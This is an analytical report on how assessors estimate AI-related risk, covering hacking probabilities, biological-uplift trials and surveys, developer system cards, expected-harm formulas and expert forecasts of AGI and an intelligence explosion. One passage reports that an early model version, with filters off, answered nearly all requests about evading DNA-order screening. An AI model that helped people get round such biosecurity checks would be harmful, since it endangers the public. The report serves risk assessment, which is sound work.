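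| More than $100 billion | 1% | 5% |

Each row needs different evidence. Incident records can help with the first row if investigators agree on when an attack counts as AI-assisted. The last row depends mostly on judgement. If the yearly chance in that row started at 1% and doubled every year instead of staying at 1%, the five-year figure would be 28%. Deaths would need a second table.

AISI's results are a reason to review all the rows at once, because the same improvement in models could help with attacks of every size. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* similarly warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". How far each probability should rise depends heavily on how well models perform against people trying to stop them, and AISI is still adding active defences to its tests.

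## Dating biological capabilities and the harm they could cause

AI can gain a biological capability years earlier than experts expect without much change in estimates of the harm. In 2025 a model matched leading virologists on a test that most experts had expected AI to pass only after 2030. Forecasters in a later survey put the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.3%, the same as an earlier panel had. They lowered their estimate to 0.2% after a trial in which AI did not help novices complete a series of laboratory tasks.

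Nobody can safely test a dangerous biological capability in full, so assessors have to rely on written tests and experiments with harmless materials, and use judgement for the rest.

### A risk estimate tied to a test score

The earlier figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the experts' median was 0.3%. They then estimated how that chance would change if tests in early 2026 showed that AI had one of 13 capabilities. When the capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments, the experts' median rose to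 1.5%. The generalists' answers were similar.

| Condition given to the experts | Median annual risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

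The last column applies the cumulative-probability formula under assumptions that the experts did not make. They estimated the risk for 2028 alone, but the column keeps that risk constant for ten years. The calculation also assumes that AI has the capability from the first day and that neither attackers nor defences change. If the capability arrived at the start of year six, the second row would give about 8.7% instead of 14%. On these figures, if the capability arrived five years earlier, it would add about five percentage points to the ten-year risk.

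Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists on the test. The institute thought AI had probably also met a second condition by giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

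Taken literally, the survey then implies that the annual risk had risen to 1.5%. A baseline forecast should already allow for the chance that AI gains the capability. Suppose an expert thought there was a 10% chance of this by early 2026. For the baseline to be 0.3%, the risk without the capability would have to be about 0.17%, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is roughly 0.3%. Once the capability has certainly arrived, only the 1.5% remains. (Medians from a group do not have to fit this equation exactly, but each person's forecasts should.)

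Experts asked to imagine AI matching virologists by early 2026 may have pictured AI improving faster than expected in every respect, including abilities that matter more than answering questions about experiments. If AI passes the test without those other abilities, the risk should rise by less than they forecast. A conditional forecast like this shows what experts would infer from a test result, but doesn't isolate the harm that the tested capability would cause.

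### A trial with 153 novices

A written test also cannot show whether a beginner could use a model's answers in a laboratory. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the non-profit Active Site, compares the problem to memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how well somebody drives. Active Site tried to measure the difference in a randomised trial from June to August 2025.

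The trial's results appear in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants were 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Staff gave participants safety training, an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Together the tasks represented the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants worked with a harmless one and did the steps separately.

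The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The groups differed by only one person, so the result gives no evidence that AI helped or hindered people in completing the core tasks.

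The trial also cannot rule out a sizeable benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

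Partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored in the last four of the trial's five tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model to pool the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is useful because it draws on much more data than nine successes, but choosing an analysis after seeing the results gives researchers more freedom to find a pattern.

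Participants did not find the models especially helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of what they were seeing, although the models could have commented on it.

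The trial is a poor guide to the worst case because some of its conditions made the task easier than a real attack and others made it harder. Participants did not have to find money, premises or materials, or connect the steps into a complete project. But they had no human help and could work only during the sessions, whereas a determined attacker would have more time. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

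Trials like this are also slow. According to METR (2026), this one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and cover models that several newer generations have since replaced. An assessor who waits for a trial to establish when a capability arrived will usually find out late.

### How forecasters reacted

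During the trial, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
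|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they know best how hard the work is. They may have forgotten how difficult it was to learn, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be partly luck. Together, the table and the earlier survey show that experts erred in both directions. Their forecasts for the virology test were at least five years too late, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. A panel may therefore underestimate one kind of progress and overestimate another, so an assessor cannot correct its forecasts by moving every date earlier.

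The 77 respondents also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. That matches the earlier survey's baseline, although the new survey used a broader definition, which should raise the estimate, all else being equal. It counted any outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and expressly included accidental as well as deliberate releases. These forecasters also answered after o3 had matched the virologists, a result that the earlier experts had associated with a risk of 1.5%. Because the panels were different, the comparison cannot show that anyone changed their mind, but it gives no sign that the capability arriving early had raised the estimate.

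Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median annual risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, or from about 3% to 2% over ten years at a constant rate. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second round. Parry and colleagues rightly see this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, and people can converge without better evidence.

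Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if somebody repeated the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in novices' success would thus raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because the forecasters saw laboratory skill as just one of several obstacles. They did not expect such a jump soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

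### Wrong advice from the models

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work needs manual skill gained through practice, which no chatbot can supply. Another is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case better models would soon change the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested the second explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

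They focused on how participants in the DNA task chose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and by what method, a decision that could be made entirely at a computer. Judging by each person's last attempt, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Another 27 used a wrong combination of pieces, and four used the wrong method. The original records had made it look as if most people failed at the bench, because 56 had requested the right pieces and only 12 went on to make the correct product. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used them.

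Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% for 12 out of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the highest possible success rate at the bench, because people with a wrong plan might have failed there anyway. The 29 who got the plan right may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so better at the bench, which is another reason to treat 41% as a ceiling.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their evidence supports that expectation for this step, but a rough calculation suggests how large the increase might be. Suppose that all 60 people had received correct advice and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If a third of those had also finished the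 other two core tasks, as in the actual trial, about eight of the 77 would have completed all three. That is just over 10%, twice the real figure and close to what forecasters expected for 2030. Based on the forecasters' own answers, it would correspond to an outbreak risk between 0.3% and 0.7%.

If bad advice was only part of the problem, AI should help novices most when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and Zhang and colleagues report that they did better than experts on some tasks. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, notes that the gap was widest on the longer and more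 complex tasks.

A critical essay, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the 4.16 figure obscures how low accuracy was, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. It adds that nobody in the study did any laboratory work, and that results were least precise on the one task that, in the essay's view, really tested dangerous capabilities. These are fair limits on what the study shows about weapons, but the contrast with Active Site's trial is still informative. Novices gained a lot from AI when they only had to find and use information, but little that could be measured when they also had to do the work by hand.

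### How hard laboratory skills are to learn

People who doubt that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon often appeal to tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained through practice and difficult to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but the judgement needed to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years to develop. They think that the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals who count on inexperience to stop an attacker are relying on a weak barrier.

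They cite the number of people who learn the basics as evidence that the basics are easy to learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Most of those people had teachers and colleagues, but an attacker working in secret might have neither. Active Site's participants are a better comparison because they worked without human guidance.

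The trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet fewer than one in fifteen completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that people who can do single steps do not quickly learn to complete the whole process. The reanalysis weakens this second point somewhat, since some of those who failed had the wrong plan rather than poor manual skills.

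If basic skills are easy to learn and hundreds of thousands of people already have them, yet almost none has tried to cause an epidemic, then a lack of skill is not the main thing preventing one. AI that teaches the basics would add relatively few people to this large group. It would be more worrying if AI supplied expert judgement, which few people have. Developers' recent assessments are largely about whether it can.

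### Developers' assessments in late 2026

Developers publish the results of such assessments in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

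In the card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic called the same decision about CB-2 "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model adds any danger, because a model can stay below it and still help a capable group considerably.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 again placed the model below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of exercises in which people used the model for up to 16 hours on harmless stand-ins for dangerous projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the results from Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas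 were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how close the arrival date is.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company rated the model "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites a trial in which two experts in pandemic science tried to draw ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new. The trial had only two experts, and their prompts were deliberately simple and open-ended,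 so a specialist who guided the model more closely might have got further.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, reports that the model scored about 61% on the virology test that o3 had passed in 2025. The baseline for individual experts is 21.6%. The score was only three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's, and scores on other biology tests went both up and down. SecureBio saw no step change in biological capability. Nineteen months after AI matched the virologists, it scored far above most of them on the test, but both companies still judged that it could not do what their highest thresholds describe.

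The scores also exclude questions that the model refused, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it. SecureBio found that, with the external filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of requests in a test about evading checks on DNA orders, whereas previous models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request, as all versions with the full safeguards had done. The danger from a model can therefore rise or fall between versions with the same knowledge.

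The Active Site trial does not necessarily contradict the first thresholds. Anthropic treats its models as able to help people with basic training, and OpenAI's "High" rating means much the same for novices, yet the novices in the trial finished no more often with AI. But the models in the trial were more than a year older, and "meaningfully help" has no numerical definition. Making someone 1.4 times as likely to complete a task might count. It is also reasonable for the companies to apply safeguards before anybody has measured an effect in a laboratory.

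### From capability to expected harm

To get from any of these results to a number of deaths, an assessor has to estimate how many people could make a pathogen, how many of them would try, how often an attempt would succeed and how bad the consequences would be. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from a research centre for AI governance, sets out a simple model of this kind for attackers who act alone. It takes its inputs from historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. In its simplest form, the calculation is

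Expected deaths per year = N × c × i × s × D

Here N is the number of people with a relevant education, c is the share of them able to make the pathogen, i is the chance that an able person tries in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic. If the product of the first four is small, it is roughly the annual probability of an epidemic. The values in this table are invented.

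| | Before AI | AI makes more people able | The same, with better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a relevant education (N) | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to make the pathogen (c) | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that an able person tries (i) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.24% |
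| Average deaths in an epidemic (D) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 |

The arrival of a capability changes only c directly. In the last column, four times as many people are able to make the pathogen, but expected deaths rise by only a fifth because a smaller share of attempts succeeds. If AI also helped attackers plan, however, s might rise along with c, and publicity about what AI can do might encourage more people to try. Because the equation multiplies averages, it also does not account for the possibility that the people most able to make a pathogen may be much less inclined to use it than the average person.

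GovAI's own scenario starts from a 0.15% annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, that probability would rise to 1.0%. GovAI estimates the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points). An assessor who assumes a different death toll per epidemic can scale the result in proportion.

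Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar medians, with wide uncertainty. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they could see GovAI's estimates. Uncertainty about each input also accumulates. If c, i, s and D could each independently be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of nine. The 1,000 expected deaths in the first column would then represent a range of about 110 to 9,000.

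Active Site's trial can supply a rough value for the change in c. Its pooled analysis of the three core tasks estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that is an increase of about 2 percentage points, a fifth of the increase in GovAI's scenario. If risk rises in proportion, the annual probability would go from 0.15% to about 0.33%. This estimate leans high, because the trial's tasks were simpler than making a real pathogen and GovAI's scenario includes help with planning. But the upper end of the trial's estimate, 2.35 times, would mean an increase of nearly 9 points, almost as large as GovAI assumed. The trial therefore makes a large effect from mid-2025 models less likely but doesn't rule it out.

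The model also leaves out groups and governments, which have more money and staff than a lone attacker and were the users Anthropic had in mind when it warned about Mythos 5. GovAI found higher damages in scenarios where AI or other tools help discover new viruses. The number of able novices matters much less for those dangers, and a trial of undergraduates would provide little evidence of when the dangers begin.

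## Reading expert forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of general AI progress give dates for broad milestones, such as AI outperforming people in most kinds of work. They matter to an assessor mainly for dangers that depend on very capable AI, such as loss of control, which nobody can track with a test like the one AISI uses for hacking. Groups of forecasters have given median dates from 2030 to 2164. Much of that range comes from differences in the milestone, the respondents and the conditions attached to the question.

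### Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received responses from 2,778 of them in October 2023. Almost all its questions were identical to those answered by 352 researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

The best-known milestone in these surveys is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers and averages the curves. The average reached 50% at 2061 in the first survey, at 2060 in the second, six years later, and at 2047 in the third, a year after that. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys probably explains much of the 13-year shift, but AI Impacts had also begun inviting authors from more conferences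 and journals.

AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, when every occupation would become fully automatable. The dates were 2138, 2164 and 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet in 2023 the researchers' date for occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks. People may picture typical tasks when asked about tasks, but the last job to be automated when asked about occupations. Those asked about occupations may also be imagining how slowly employers would replace their staff, although AI Impacts asked only when such machines could be built.

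Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. In 2016, researchers gave later dates when AI Impacts named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year. In 2023, the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea. That objection is weak when applied to questions about dates.

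### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their answers. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and months of debate did little to close the gap.

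For one question, forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The superforecasters' median was about 20% for 2050 and about 75% for 2100.

In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose outcomes were then known. On four AI questions, three about benchmark scores and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

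Both groups had therefore underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Across all the questions that had resolved, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who worried more about extinction were no more or less accurate than the rest. An assessor can't use the tournament's results so far to decide which group to believe about 2100.

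### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Studies have found that such forecasters stay accurate for years, but the evidence comes from geopolitical questions.

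The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

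The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and 2047. Press reports and arguments often drop the condition, which makes the forecasts sound earlier than they are. The experts' conditional dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying each chance by 80% gives

- 0.80 × 25% = 20% by 2039
- 0.80 × 50% = 40% by 2050
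- 0.80 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The chance reaches 50% halfway between the last two, in about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, since group medians need not multiply exactly.

The same calculation puts the superforecasters' estimate at 40% by 2047, about twice what superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave for 2050. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different members and the 2022 group had to predict Bostrom's opinion instead of the panel's.

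The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in 2026 provide a better measure of changing opinion. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

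This kind of survey is easy to misread, as an earlier question shows. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would eventually pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panelist who was certain that 30% would pick "rapid" would have answered 30% while seeing no chance that a majority would pick it. After critics pointed out the error, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had presented the panel.

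### Forecasts from people close to the field

People who follow AI most closely tend to give earlier dates. Around the start of 2025, a self-selected group of forecasters gave a median of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as having some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Sources differ on what the milestone covered. Epoch AI says it seemed to include robotics, whereas the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says it covered every cognitive task.

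*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports forecasts from 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026. Their median forecast for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy was 2033.

Some individuals have changed their forecasts much more than any panel has. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reasons are AI's rapid success in mathematics, including solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and signs that AI is already speeding up AI research.

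Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They differed mostly over whether AI could keep improving itself through better software alone, with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thought the evidence for such a feedback loop was insufficient, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

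Other forecasters have hardly changed their forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview and again on Patel's podcast in 2023.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

| Asked in | Who answered | Milestone | Median or stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 and 2023 | Legg | Human-level AI | 2028 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Machines can do every task | 2061 |
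| 2016 | Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Same survey | Every occupation | 2164 |
| June–October 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 20% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| October 2023 | Same survey | Every occupation | 2116 |
| About the start of 2025 | Self-selected forecasters | Every task, or every cognitive task | 2030 |
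| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | Panel of superforecasters | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| November 2026 | Patel | At least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
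| November 2026 | Erdil | Explosion yielding AI above any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Same | Over 50% before 2029 |

Pairs of rows that differ mainly in one respect show how much each difference can matter.

| Main difference | Forecasts compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Every task and every occupation, 2023 | 69 years |
| Respondents | AI researchers in 2023 and self-selected forecasters just over a year later, for every task | 17 years |
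| Date of the survey | AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, for every task | 13 years |
| Condition | The 2026 experts with and without the assumption that AGI comes before 2100 | About 8 years |
| Type of forecaster | Experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel | 3 years |

The gaps do not add up to the total spread, and only the first comes from a randomised comparison. Still, the largest gap was between people from the same pool who answered in the same month. When two groups give dates that are far apart, an assessor should compare the definitions before concluding that one group is more optimistic about AI.

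Some of the disagreement is real. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities for the same event at the same time, and they could identify the assumption they disagreed on. The forecasts of the safety leaders and the 2026 experts were also 17 years apart on fairly similar milestones. The condition attached to the experts' forecast doesn't explain this gap, since removing it would make the gap wider.

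### Selection and herding

Self-selection may have skewed the Delphi study, and it could also affect AI Impacts' surveys, since well under a quarter of the researchers invited to each one took part. Among the self-selected forecasters of 2025, 90% expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their median mostly reflects who chose to answer, so it is not a reliable measure of what AI experts in general think.

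The median forecast can also shift over time because the group of forecasters changes. Suppose five forecasters give 2030, 2035, 2050, 2060 and 2080, with a median of 2050. If the two with the latest dates leave and two newcomers give 2032 and 2040, the median falls to 2035 although nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) avoids this problem by following individuals who have published several forecasts. They mostly moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and towards later ones in 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved towards earlier dates again.

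Forecasters who change their estimates together may be responding sensibly to the same news, or they may be herding, or adjusting to one another's opinions. One could suspect herding in the safety leaders' survey. A reader commented that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent advocates of those ideas before polling them.

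Agreement adds less information when forecasters share their errors. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 59 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their combined forecasts are worth about two independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves fewer than nine. Nobody has measured the true correlation for these groups, but forecasters rely on much of the same evidence. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's task time horizons informed the project's original model, and many other forecasters extrapolate the same series. An error in METR's measurements would push all their dates in the same direction.

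### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's scores on tests. The 2022 tournament is the clearest case, and most biosecurity experts predicted that AI would succeed on a virology test years later than it did. The 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. Its median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected this by 2028. During the survey, METR published an estimate that Mythos Preview could complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate, close to the 3.4 or 3.5 hours that the two groups expected by the end of the year.

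Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, which is about five months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or ten months at its original doubling time of seven. The model was introduced in April 2026, so even the slower rate would reach eight hours by about February 2027. This is an extrapolation, but growth would have to slow to a fraction of either rate for the experts' forecast of 2030 to be right.

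AI's effects outside tests have been harder to predict, and forecasters have erred in both directions. They overestimated how much chatbots would help novices in the Active Site laboratory trial. The self-selected group of 2025 overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public concern, but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, the group's benchmark forecasts were about right. Forecasts have commonly been too low on benchmarks and too high on effects, but there are exceptions.

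That group's success in predicting a year of benchmark scores is also weak support for its median forecast of 2030 for when machines will do every task. A forecaster can predict next year's scores mostly by extending a trend, but predicting that date also requires guessing which abilities the benchmarks miss and how long those will take.

### The pace of organisations

AI's effects may be late or small because people and institutions change more slowly than models do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the right response is to study how to make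 trials faster, and they criticise both those who ignore such bottlenecks and those who want to preserve them.

The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI with electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.

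Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

Patel replies persuasively that an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Patel adds that a laboratory mainly wants methods that train better models, with or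 without a new theory, and can test them by experiment. On that view, an agent that writes poor papers could still find valuable improvements.

How much this would speed up research depends on the work that AI cannot do. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest stays at its old pace, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI made 90% of the work 100 times as fast and the rest stayed at its old pace, research as a whole would go about nine times as fast. Erdil described an explosion as roughly ten years of progress in six months, which is a 20-fold acceleration. That would be impossible if more than 5% of the work stayed at its old pace, however fast AI did the rest. The work that isn't sped up might include waiting for large experiments to run or deciding which problems deserve them. Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the work this is,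 and a doubling on well-scoped tasks is far less than a 20-fold acceleration.

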